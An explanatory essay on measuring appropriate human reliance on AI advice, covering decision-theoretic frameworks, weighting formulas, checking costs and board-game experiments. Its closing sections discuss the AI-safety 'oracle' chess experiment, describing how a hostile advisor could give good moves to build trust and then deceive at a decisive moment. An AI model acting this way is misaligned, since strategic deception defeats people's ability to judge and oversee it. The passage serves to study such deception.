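A total score for appropriate reliance can also rise without any improvement in people's judgement. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the total. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet when the advice was wrong, people overrode it at similar rates, 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell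 correct from incorrect advice.

### Good advice that happens to fail

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. They also imagine two identical loan applications. An AI predicts that neither applicant will default, but one does. On the outcome-based standard, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing distinguished the two cases when she decided.

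Fok and Weld instead propose strategy-graded reliance, which judges the decision to follow advice by its expected outcome. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in cases where the AI turns out to be wrong.

How well a user can expect to do depends on what she knows. If she knows only her own and the AI's past record, she should always follow whichever has done better, and she can never beat it. With more information, she can decide case by case. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know that snow makes its readings unreliable. The recommendation itself can also help her decide. If an AI rarely raises a false alarm but often misses real problems, she can accept its alarms and focus on checking the cases it passes as safe.

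People can also rely on AI advice perfectly and still differ widely in how well they perform. Fok and Weld describe two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both rely on it perfectly, because they can see at once when it is right and otherwise answer for themselves. Alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI, the first is right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and the second 55%.

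Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman developed the objection into a formal theory in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They point out that the outcome-based standard can lead researchers to contradictory conclusions. People who get advice often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI, which suggests that they follow it too little. But when researchers count the errors, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people follow it too much.

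Someone can make more errors by over-relying on an AI than by under-relying on it and still do better by following it every time. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements and a person follows it in 90 of them, chosen at random. She can expect to accept wrong advice 18 times (over-reliance) and reject correct advice 8 times (under-reliance). She can then expect to be right 74 times, compared with 80 if she always followed the AI.

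### Separating how much from when

Guo and colleagues treat a person with an AI advisor as someone choosing between two recommendations, her own first answer and the AI's. They write her reliance level as a conditional probability:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own first answer)

They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same choices, knows how the available information relates to the truth, and always picks the recommendation with the higher expected payoff.

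Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. A visible cue marks 20 of the questions. The AI is right on only 5 of those, but on 65 of the other 80. The cue could be a type of question that the AI handles badly, or a low confidence score. The usefulness of a confidence score depends on what researchers call confidence alignment, the degree to which the AI's confidence and the person's own, taken together, rise with the true probability.

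The rational baseline is the best score available to someone who must always follow the same party. Always following the AI scores 70 and never following it scores 30, so the baseline is 70. The rational benchmark is the best expected score for someone who uses all the information. That person follows the AI except when the cue appears, and scores 65 + 15 = 80. The 10-point difference is the value of rational complementation, the most that combining the two recommendations can add to the better one alone. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 80 of the 100 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 0.8. Guo and colleagues say that a person over-relies if her level is higher and under-relies if it is lower.

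Now take someone who ignores the cue and follows the AI 60 times at random. She can expect to be right in 42 of the cases where she follows it (60 × 0.7) and in 12 of those where she doesn't (40 × 0.3), for a total of 54, which is 26 points below the benchmark. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score that anyone could get at her reliance level. If she had to follow the AI exactly 60 times, she should have done so only in cases without the cue:

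60 × (65/80) + 20 × (15/80) + 15 = 48.75 + 3.75 + 15 = 67.5

She loses 12.5 points (80 − 67.5) because she follows the AI too rarely, and 13.5 points (67.5 − 54) because she follows it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss, and they divide both by the value of complementation so that studies with different payoffs can be compared. Here that gives 12.5 / 10 = 1.25 and 13.5 / 10 = 1.35. A loss above 1 means the person lost more through that mistake than an ideal combination of person and AI could have gained.

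| What the person does | Reliance level | Expected score | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never follows | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| follows 60 times at random | 0.6 | 54 | 18 | 28 |
| follows 60 times, never when the cue appears | 0.6 | 67.5 | 11.25 | 21.25 |
| follows 80 times at random | 0.8 | 62 | 24 | 14 |
| follows except when the cue appears | 0.8 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
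| always follows | 1 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

By the outcome-based standard, the person who follows the AI 60 times at random over-relies on it 18 times, although she follows it too little. By the same standard, even the ideal decision-maker over-relies 15 times and under-relies 5 times, although nobody with the same information could have expected to do better.

Guo and colleagues define over-reliance by the overall rate, so their verdict on the random follower doesn't show how often she over-relied in individual cases. She followed the AI in about 12 of the 20 cases with the cue, where her own answer had the higher expected score, and rejected its advice in about 32 of the 80 cases without it. Judged case by case on the expectation-based standard, she over-relied about 12 times and under-relied about 32 times. She lost 6 points by over-relying and 20 by under-relying, which again adds up to 26.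 Guo and colleagues count some of these mistakes as poor discrimination rather than as too much or too little reliance. This is a reasonable convention, but under it someone can have exactly the right reliance level and still do badly, like the person in the table who follows 80 times at random.

The two losses have different remedies. Someone who can't use the cue does better the more often she follows the AI, and best if she always does, while someone who can use it should stop following the AI in those 20 cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly distinguishes between people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and their general reluctance to take advice. In its analysis, a better ability to tell them apart raises accuracy, and less reluctance also helps when the AI is much better than the person.

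Measuring losses in points also shows when a difference in reliance doesn't matter. If neither the person nor the AI has any information about the question, reliance levels of 10% and 90% have the same expected score. Comparing only the levels could make one of them look like a serious mistake.

### Three experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments. In the first, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with varying amounts of AI help. Lai and Tan had found that people did better and accepted more advice when the AI gave them more information. Guo and colleagues re-analyzed the five conditions in which people saw the AI's verdict. In almost all of them, people would have scored higher by following the AI every time, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only slightly by also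 using people's own answers. The experiment could therefore test whether people followed a better advisor, but they had almost no chance to achieve complementarity.

People did better when the experimenters told them the AI's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of influential words. Reliance losses were similar in the two conditions, so the difference came from discrimination losses. This is slightly puzzling, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review. Guo and colleagues suggest that people can learn from the figure, but not from a heatmap, how the AI's answers relate to the truth.

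The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used an AI about as accurate as its users. The re-analysis covered its multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from failing to distinguish the questions on which they should accept the AI's answer from those on which they shouldn't. Helping these people recognise the AI's mistakes would therefore have done more for them than telling them to trust it less.

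In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people read defendants' profiles and predicted whether they would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, and others had to make their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. According to the re-analysis, people who answered first came closer to the right amount of reliance (a smaller reliance loss) but were slightly worse at choosing which cases to rely on the AI for (a larger discrimination loss). On the same scale, people also did better when they stated a probability of re-arrest than when they gave a yes-or-no answer.

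The sizes of these discrimination losses call for some caution because the rational benchmark can be hard to calculate. It requires knowing how likely each party is to be right given everything visible in a case, which is easy with a single cue but very hard when every case is a different text. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound instead. For the upper bound, they treat the experiment's data as the whole truth, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows which recommendation is right in each case. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and work out which party does better in each group. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. However, a loss measured against the upper bound includes errors that nobody could have foreseen, so it brings back some of the hindsight they set out to remove.

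### How far to move an estimate

Guo and colleagues' framework covers choices between two recommendations. Someone estimating a number can also choose a value between the two, so she needs to know how much weight to give the advice.

Suppose that neither her estimates nor the AI's are biased, meaning that they are too high as often as too low and right on average. Let h be the typical size of her errors and a the typical size of the AI's, both measured as standard deviations. Let r be the correlation between the errors. If r is 0, the two make unrelated mistakes, and if it is close to 1, they tend to go wrong together. Her final estimate gives weight w to the advice:

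final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

The error of the final estimate is the same weighted mixture of the two errors, so its average square is

(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·a

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, take the derivative with respect to w and set it to zero:

−2(1 − w)h² + 2w·a² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·h·a = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives

w = (h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2·r·h·a)

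Suppose a woman's guesses at the number of coins in a jar typically miss by 10 and the AI's by 5. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI's guess is 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8. When she guesses 200 and the AI says 220, she should answer 216. Her typical error falls to about 4.5 coins, slightly less than the AI's 5, because her guess adds information even though it is less accurate.

If r is 0.5, the best weight is (100 − 25) / (100 + 25 − 50) = 1. She should now answer 220 and give her own guess no weight, although both are exactly as accurate as before. The weight reaches 1 whenever r equals a/h. This happens when her error is the AI's error plus unrelated mistakes of her own, as it would be if she had worked from the same evidence as the AI and handled it less well. Preemption then gives the best estimate. If r is lower, her guess contains information that the AI's lacks, and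 the total evidence view does better. Part of the philosophical dispute therefore depends on how strongly the two sets of errors are correlated.

If r is higher, the formula gives a weight above 1. At r = 0.8 the weight is 1.33, so she should answer about 227, beyond the AI's estimate. This is because the two tend to err in the same direction and her errors are larger, so a low guess from her suggests that the AI's estimate is also somewhat low. Few people could use this safely, because the weight changes quickly with r, and r is hard to estimate.

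The formula also shows that if the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, whatever the correlation between their errors, as long as it is below 1. That supports the 50% benchmark that Bailey and colleagues used for advice in general. But if the person's typical error is 10, the AI's is 5, and the errors are uncorrelated, a weight of 0.5 gives a typical error of 5.6, which is worse than adopting the AI's estimate. At 0.37, the average weight in their meta-analysis for advisors with a neutral description, the typical error would be 6.6. With uncorrelated errors, an even split is more accurate than the AI alone only if the person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the AI's.

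All this assumes that the estimates are unbiased. If the person knows that the AI guesses 20 coins too high on average, they should subtract 20 from its estimate before weighting it.

### When to check the advice

So far the person has had to act on what she already knew. Often she can find out more, by looking up a source, ordering a test or working through the problem again, but this takes time and effort. Checking is worthwhile only if

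(chance of catching an error) × (loss avoided by catching it) > cost of checking

The chance of catching an error is the chance that the AI is wrong multiplied by the chance that a check would reveal it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. Suppose one citation in a hundred is false, looking up a false citation would always expose it, and filing one would cost a lawyer £5,000. Checking a citation is then worth £50, far more than a few minutes of her time. If a false citation in her private notes would cost her only £10 in wasted effort, the check is worth 10p, and she can reasonably skip it.

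Ibrahim and colleagues note that people with limited time and attention may accept a model's output without verifying it, especially when a task demands more than they can process. They treat this as a source of over-reliance. Under the checking rule, skipping verification can be reasonable or mistaken, depending on how serious an error would be.

A check can also do harm, if it leads someone to overturn correct advice. We then have to subtract the expected harm from such false alarms from the benefit in the rule. This may be why general scepticism can backfire. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), people classified images with help from a simulated AI whose advice got worse partway through. Those told to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions. The experiments were fairly small, with 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online,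 but their result fits the rule, since telling people to review everything doesn't make them better at telling which advice is wrong.

A good explanation can make an AI's advice easier to check. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the path, she only has to check whether it crosses a wall. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Similarly, a Connect Four player can easily check a claim that a move wins at once, but a drawing of one good continuation doesn't prove that no other move is better.

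Fok and Weld sorted the results of 29 experimental tasks by whether the AI's explanations let people verify its answer. In the five tasks where the explanations did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, people working with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Five tasks is a small number, and Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification. Still, the checking rule would predict this pattern, because most explanations in these studies showed which features had influenced the AI, and people can rarely tell from that whether its answer is right.

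Free advice can even lead to worse decisions by making checks no longer worth the effort. Suppose a doctor has to decide between two equally likely diagnoses. A correct diagnosis is worth 100 points, and a test that always gives the right answer takes time and effort worth 25 points. Without advice she can expect 50 points by guessing and 75 by testing, so she runs the test and is always right. If she then gets an AI that is right 80% of the time, she can expect 80 points by following it. The test would add only 0.2 × 100 = 20 points, less than the 25 it takes, so she skips it. She is better off, but one patient in five now gets the wrong diagnosis. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, she would still run the test.

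Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse the general problem in *Does AI Help or Harm?* They measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting the effort spent reaching it, since the decision-maker often bears that effort privately. In their model, she can buy any amount of information, at a price that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. They prove that under these conditions, AI advice never makes decisions worse on average when there are only two states of the world. This result doesn't apply to the doctor's test, which has a fixed price and can't be bought in part.

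Even in Chen and colleagues' model, advice can do harm when there are three possible states. For example, a patient may have a mild condition that treatment helps a little (worth 1), a severe one that it helps a lot (worth 3), or one in which it does damage (−3). Without advice, the doctor runs tests before deciding. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them, even though they would have improved her decision. Chen and colleagues also show that, wherever such harm is possible, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them.

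The doctor applies the checking rule correctly to what she herself gains and loses, so these results don't make her irrational. But when she skips a check, she saves the effort and the patient suffers the consequences of any error. If the rule is meant to show whether a check is worthwhile for everyone affected, it has to count the patient's loss in full. A hospital could also require the test or pay for the time it takes.

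### What people could have known

The expectation-based standard is fairer than the outcome-based one, but it assumes that people know the relevant probabilities. Someone who uses an AI at home rarely knows how often it is right when it disagrees with them, let alone how strongly its errors correlate with their own. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a language model's answer may be partly correct or a matter of opinion, in which case it is unclear what the probability of its being right means.

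The same problem affects laboratory studies. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers may attribute a poor result to bias only if they gave participants the information a rational person would have needed to do better. If participants see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella, researchers should score the choice by whether it made sense given the forecast, not by whether it rained. Participants also have to know the scoring rule. Otherwise, one person may try above all to stay dry while another tries to avoid carrying an umbrella needlessly, and their answers are not comparable.

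Participants who receive AI advice also need a way to learn how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which people decide whether to book a flight after seeing its details and an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed. Even a perfectly rational participant can't work out how likely a delay is unless the researchers first show them a sample of past flights with the AI's predictions and the outcomes.

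Few studies meet this requirement. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 had, in at least one condition, given participants enough information to support such a conclusion. The other 29 didn't establish that people reasoned badly, though they may have measured accurately what people did.

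The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They paid participants for each correct answer, so the goal was clear. But participants received only a general description and two practice reviews with feedback, with no figures for the AI's accuracy, so they could not have known that it would be right on exactly half of the reviews ahead. A participant who followed it every time would have been worse off, but she might have had good reason to expect software built for the task to do better than she could.

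The random follower in the example with 100 disagreements might have a similar defence. The cue was visible, but she may not have known what it meant. After ten disagreements she would have seen it only about twice, and even if the AI had been wrong both times, that could easily have been chance. If she knew only that the AI was right in 70% of disagreements, her best expected score was 70, from always following it. She would then be responsible for at most 16 of the 26 points she lost. If she had no idea how accurate the AI was, she might not be responsible for any of them.

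## Board games with a computable best move

People who receive advice repeatedly can learn how good it is, even if nobody tells them at the start. Participants in the Connect Four experiment by Dunning and colleagues had ten games to learn this.

### The Connect Four experiment

A Connect Four board has only 42 spaces, so every game ends. A computer can therefore classify every position by working backwards from finished games. A position is a win for the player whose turn it is if at least one of her moves leaves her opponent in a lost position. It is a loss if all her moves leave her opponent in a won position, and otherwise it is a draw. A move is a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Researchers can use this classification to grade both the player's moves and the AI's.

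Computation doesn't always identify a single move to play. Several moves may be equally good, and then players can choose their own over the AI's without worsening their position. In a lost position no move counts as a mistake, although some moves are harder for a fallible opponent to answer correctly.

Dunning and colleagues gave each participant one of six versions of the advisor, which varied in the network's level of training (three levels) and in whether it displayed recommendations as categories or probabilities. Participants with the highly trained network improved but soon plateaued, which Dunning and colleagues attribute to uncritical reliance. Those with the less trained networks relied on them too little. The display format had no effect on how well people played or what they chose.

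People can easily rely too little on a weak advisor, because an advisor can blunder often and still be worth following. Suppose a beginner and a poorly trained network propose different moves 100 times. The network's move is better in 45 cases, the beginner's is better in 30, and the two are equally good in 25. If their mistakes are about equally serious, the beginner would do better by always following the network than by never following it. But she will see it make many mistakes, and may well conclude that it is no good.

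Tournament chess players can be just as reluctant to follow an advisor who is clearly better than they are, at least when the advisor is human. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked 102 players in Lebanon to judge who was ahead, and by how much, in 20 positions from past games, with four possible answers for each. Chess is unsolved, but modern engines agree so closely on such evaluations that their answers can be treated as correct. Without advice, the higher-rated half of the players were right 41.8% of the time and the lower-rated half 31.2%. The players then saw the answers of either an International Master, who was right on 75% of the positions, or a casual player, who was right on 15%.

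Some participants knew when the advice came from the master, whose rating was higher than anyone's in the sample. When they disagreed with him, the stronger players kept their own answer 52.5% of the time and the weaker players 46.8%. Bouacida and colleagues compared participants with a rule of following the advice if the adviser's expected accuracy was higher than the participant's own. Across all participants, including those who didn't know which adviser they had, the rule would have raised scores after the master's advice by 22 percentage points for the stronger players and 30 for the weaker ones.

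Participants could not have calculated these losses because they had not seen the master's score, but his rating left little doubt that he judged positions better than they did. By the expectation-based standard, they under-relied on him. Tournament chess players have more reason to trust their own judgement than most people have at Connect Four, which may be why they resisted a strong advisor while Dunning and colleagues' participants did not.

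### Winning and learning

It isn't obvious that participants with the strong network did anything wrong by being "uncritical". Someone who always follows an advisor plays exactly as well as the advisor does, so her final moves stop improving once she starts. If she only wants to win, always following the network is a mistake only if she could have caught some of its errors, for example by noticing that it had overlooked three discs in a row.

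A plateau in the moves she proposes before seeing the advice would be more worrying, because it would mean that she had stopped learning. But she can learn from the advice without rejecting it. She can propose the third column, see that the network recommends the fifth, try to work out why, and then play the fifth anyway. Wanting to learn is a reason to spend time and effort thinking about the advice, but it is seldom a reason to overrule it. Dunning and colleagues conclude that the value of their networks depended partly on whether users could learn from the advice.

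Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied how the way people use a strong advisor relates to how they play later without it. They gave 139 people a Connect Four puzzle and 111 others a puzzle from Othello, a game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. Li and colleagues provided a chat assistant based on GPT-5.5 and supplied it with the best next move, so that it would rarely be wrong. People could ask the assistant for that move or talk through their own ideas with it. Everyone then played one or two similar puzzles alone.

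In Othello, people who more often asked the assistant what to play did better while they had it (a correlation of 0.38 with their final number of discs) and worse once they no longer had it (−0.22). People who more often explained their own thinking to the assistant did about the same as others on the first puzzle (−0.05) but played better afterwards (0.36). Connect Four players who explained their thinking also did better later.

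People who mostly asked the assistant for moves seem to have won some extra discs at the time and ended up about as skilled as if they had practised alone. Li and colleagues had another 100 people play the Othello puzzles without any AI. On the first puzzle, this group averaged 21.5 discs, against 27.3 for those with the assistant. On the later puzzles, the people who had used the assistant were ahead by only a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. Only those who had explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages clearly beat the group without AI, by 1.8 discs.

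Li and colleagues did not tell anyone which approach to take, so the people who explained their thinking may have been more interested in the game. Differences in prior skill did not explain the result, though skill was measured only by a self-rating and one unaided first move. People who had used the assistant also rated their later, unaided play higher than people who had never had it rated theirs, although they played hardly any better.

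A player who wants to understand a move may need more than the move itself. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, compared hints with and without reasons in chess endgames, where few pieces remain. Sixty players who knew the rules but were not experts took part on three consecutive days. Each day, they played three games without help, three practice games, and three more without help. The groups differed only in the practice games:

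- One group had no help.
- Another saw the best move highlighted on the board.
- Another saw the highlighted move and a reason for it, which a program derived from the chess engine's own scoring of the position.
- The last saw the highlighted move and fuller reasons, which also mentioned captures, checks and approaching checkmates.

Das and Chernova compared the groups on games played without help, so they measured learning rather than reliance. Players who had practised with bare hints did no better than players who had practised without hints. Players who had received the fuller reasons won significantly more than both groups. Players who had received only the engine-based reasons showed no significant gain, but they did not do significantly worse than those who had received the fuller reasons. With only about 15 players in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.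 The fuller reasons also gave players extra information about the position, such as a warning that checkmate was near, so they may have taught people what to look for rather than why a particular move was best.

Occasional bare advice can also affect the rest of the game. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment by Poulidis and co-authors with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 titled masters. At certain critical moments, an AI revealed the best move in some games, only flagged the moment as critical in others, and gave no help in the rest. Revealing the move improved that move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Flagging the moment improved both that move and later ones. Flags gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of revealed moves, but helped weaker players less.

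Both kinds of help were better than none, so players were still right to follow the revealed moves. But a player who knows she will soon have to play without help has a reason to keep calculating, even when she is sure the advice is correct. One participant admitted to getting lazy and trusting the moves without calculating.

### Good moves that the player cannot follow up

Players may have made mistakes after following good advice because they became lazy, or because the best move took them into positions they would not have chosen and did not understand. Poulidis and co-authors call the decline an "uncharted waters" effect, which suggests partly both explanations.

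The second explanation reveals a gap in the solved-game standard, which defines the best move by assuming that both sides play perfectly afterwards. Suppose a chess player has two options. The first wins by force if she finds five difficult moves in a row, and she has an 80% chance of finding each one. The second leads to a simple position that she would win 60% of the time. An engine recommends the first, but she would complete the winning sequence only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. Unless she has a good chance of still winning after a mistake, she should choose the second.

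Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, turned this idea into a method for giving advice. For each available move, they estimated the result a player of a given strength could expect if she made that move and then played on without help. They recommended the move with the highest estimate. To make the estimates, they trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict the moves players at each rating would make and how their games would end.

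Twenty chess club players tested the method in a total of 600 games. Each player took over a position after their side's move had been chosen by the new method, by the engine Stockfish, or by the model's prediction of what a human would play. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the new method's move than after Stockfish's. The gap was over 35 percentage points for the weakest players, and there was no difference among the strongest.

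Narayanan and colleagues had picked positions in which they expected a large gap. In simulations with randomly chosen positions, the advantage over Stockfish was only a little over two percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for players rated 2400. So an engine's best move is usually good advice even for a weak player, but occasionally very bad. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, a 2025 paper, describes the same difficulty, which is that engines often recommend sequences most players can't work out.

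The advantage also depends on how often players receive advice. In simulated games, players rated 800 did better with the adapted moves if they received advice on no more than about half of their turns. For players rated 2400, the limit was about 5%. Beyond those limits, Stockfish's moves were better, because the engine would usually be available to advise on the follow-up moves.

In Dunning and colleagues' experiment, participants received a recommendation on every turn, so the computed best move was a suitable standard for anyone who meant to keep following the advice. It is less suitable for someone who follows only some of it. A player who accepts an ambitious move and then overrules the advisor on the next turn may do worse than if she had ignored it both times. The value of each choice depends on her other choices in the game, and an experimenter who scores each one separately can miss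 this.

### Advice in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, a good move for the advisor differs even more from a good move for the player. Seven powers compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and reveal them together, so the value of a move depends on promises that only some of them know about. Researchers therefore measure results by the points each player gains or loses.

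Gu and colleagues built an advisor called Pholus, which showed players the moves and messages that Cicero would have chosen in their place. They ran twelve games of about three hours each with 41 players, some of whom had never played before. Two to five people played in each game, along with copies of Cicero, which won eight of the twelve. On every turn, Gu and colleagues randomly assigned each player to receive no advice, suggested messages, suggested moves, or both.

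| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These percentages include suggestions that matched what the player already intended, so they don't measure reliance. Some veterans said the advice often agreed with their own moves. The percentages also leave out partial influence, because players often reworded a suggested message before sending it and could reject a set of moves while still using some of them.

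At the start of a turn, about 80% of the moves novices had entered matched the advice on average. By the end of the turn, after they had negotiated, the match had fallen by about 10%.

Advice was associated with slightly better results. Gu and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the points a player gained or lost in a turn from the kind of advice, the player's experience, the power they controlled and the stage of the game. The coefficient was about −0.05 for turns without advice, small and positive for suggested moves, largest for moves and messages together, and negative for messages alone. Novices received both kinds of advice in five games. Only one novice was eliminated, although the game usually eliminates three or four players, and in the other four games the novices finished with more territory than they had started with. Five games are too few to be strong evidence, especially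 because luck and other players' alliances affect who survives.

Gu and colleagues also conclude that advice can help players who don't follow it. In one game, the player controlling Austria was considering a gamble in the Balkans that depended on Italy and Russia cooperating. Pholus suggested a defensive opening instead. The player did neither, but allied with Italy against Turkey and kept a unit back in case Russia attacked. The advice seems to have alerted the player to a danger, which they dealt with in a different way.

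The statistical evidence that players benefit from advice they reject is indirect. The regression compares turns with and without advice, whether or not players accepted it. Since they accepted so little, some of the gain plausibly came from advice they only read. But novices accepted about a third of the suggested moves, and those could account for much of the improvement. The effect of rejected advice would be hard to isolate, because players choose what to reject and may reject most often when they already have a good plan. If the benefit is real, a reliance level doesn't measure it, because someone who uses the advice to improve her own plan and plays that gets the same score as someone who never looked at it.

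Veterans rejected nearly 94% of the moves suggested by a program that was beating most of the players. Some of these refusals were probably sensible, even though the rate suggests severe under-reliance. Pholus sometimes recommended attacking a power that the player wanted as an ally. Veterans also found it short-sighted in complicated situations, where it did not account for how allies might work together. Cicero's move might have been best for Cicero but not for the player, because Cicero would have negotiated differently before and after the move, and the player had already made promises of their own.

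### Advisors who may want the player to lose

Pholus could misjudge what a player wanted, but it wasn't designed to make anyone lose. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed an experiment with advisors that might be designed to make the player lose. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can act on the world only by exchanging messages with people. The experiment was meant as preparation for a future oracle that is far more intelligent than its users and has goals nobody can verify.

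One paper proposes an experiment in which a chess player receives advice from a single oracle that plays much better than she does. Its developers have trained it either to make her win or to make her lose. She knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one she has. She chooses a move before seeing the advice, then either keeps it or switches to one the oracle suggests. Developers would first train both oracles over millions of games with another AI as the player, and people would play later. The paper reports no results.

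To decide whether to follow such an oracle, the player can compare what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose that honest advice adds *g* to her chance of winning and hostile advice takes away *l*. If *p* is the probability that the oracle is honest, following it changes her chance of winning by

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

This is above zero only if

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

If honest advice raises her chance of winning by 20 percentage points and hostile advice lowers it by 50, she should follow the oracle only if the probability that it is honest is above 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 71%. If the oracle is equally likely to be honest or hostile, following it would lower her chance of winning by 15 points on average (0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.15), so she should ignore it.

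The threshold is lower when she has less to lose. In the extreme case, honest advice guarantees a win and hostile advice guarantees a loss. If her chance of winning unaided is *b*, then *g* is 1 − *b* and *l* is *b*, so the threshold is *b*. She should follow the oracle whenever it is more likely to be honest than she is to win without it. If she has a 5% chance of winning unaided, she should follow an oracle that is probably hostile, as long as it has more than a 5% chance of being honest, but if she has a 95% chance, she should follow it only if she is almost certain that it is honest.

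Miller and colleagues make the same point with a simpler game. A prize is behind one of *N* doors, and the oracle knows which. The player has a 1/*N* chance of guessing correctly, so she should open the door the oracle names if the probability that it is friendly is greater than 1/*N*. With ten doors, an oracle that is 85% likely to be hostile is still worth following, because it gives her a 15% chance of the prize instead of 10%.

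The calculation so far assumes that she can't judge the advice at all. If she can recognise and refuse some bad moves, hostile advice will hurt her less. But she will also refuse some excellent moves that look strange to her, so honest advice will help her less. Suppose the harm from hostile advice falls from 50 points to 20 and the benefit of honest advice falls from 20 points to 15. The threshold then drops from 71% to 0.2 / 0.35, or about 57%. Miller and colleagues point out that a friendly oracle would have to suggest strong moves that also look strong to her. It could not simply tell her that it was friendly, since a hostile oracle could say the same.

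### Why good advice does not prove good intentions

Counting how often the oracle's advice has been good can give a misleading estimate of *p*, because one bad move at a critical moment is enough to lose a game of chess. An oracle that gives 39 good moves and one disastrous one has given good advice 97.5% of the time. Miller and colleagues argue that a hostile oracle would have to behave roughly like this, because a player who saw obviously bad suggestions would stop listening.

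Suppose an honest oracle gives a good move 95% of the time, because even strong players make mistakes, and a hostile one gives a good move 90% of the time. If the oracle is equally likely to be honest or hostile at the start, a run of 20 good moves multiplies the odds that it is honest by (0.95 / 0.90)²⁰, or about 2.9. The probability that it is honest rises from 50% to about 75%, just above the 71% threshold.

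Suppose the hostile oracle gives only good moves until it is ready to give a bad one. It will always produce 20 good moves in a row, whereas the honest oracle will do so only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). After such a run, the probability that the oracle is honest is 0.36 / (0.36 + 1), or about 26%. The flawless start should make the player more suspicious, but if she doesn't know the hostile oracle's strategy, she will probably take it as a sign of honesty.

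A good track record is a reason to defer to an authority when its errors are accidents, because the next case is then likely to resemble the earlier ones. But a hostile advisor can choose when to be wrong. Recording whether players who followed the oracle won their games is safer than counting its good moves, since an oracle could suggest mostly good moves and still ruin every game with a bad one. However, collecting this evidence takes many games, and a hostile oracle could give good advice in all of them until a more important game came along.

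Deception is also risky for the oracle, as Miller and colleagues note. If the oracle gives too many good moves, the player may reach a position that she can win by herself. If it sets a trap and the opponent doesn't exploit it, she may notice what the advice would have led to and stop listening.

People do respond to how helpful an adviser is. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* describes a laboratory game in which 16 human advisers made recommendations to players. Four said afterwards that they had generally meant to help, and they were right 85% of the time. Nine had mainly tried to increase their own pay, and they were right 74% of the time. Players gave more weight to advice from the more helpful advisers. But they could have identified those advisers by accuracy alone, which would not work against an adviser who is accurate until the decisive moment.

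### Deception Chess

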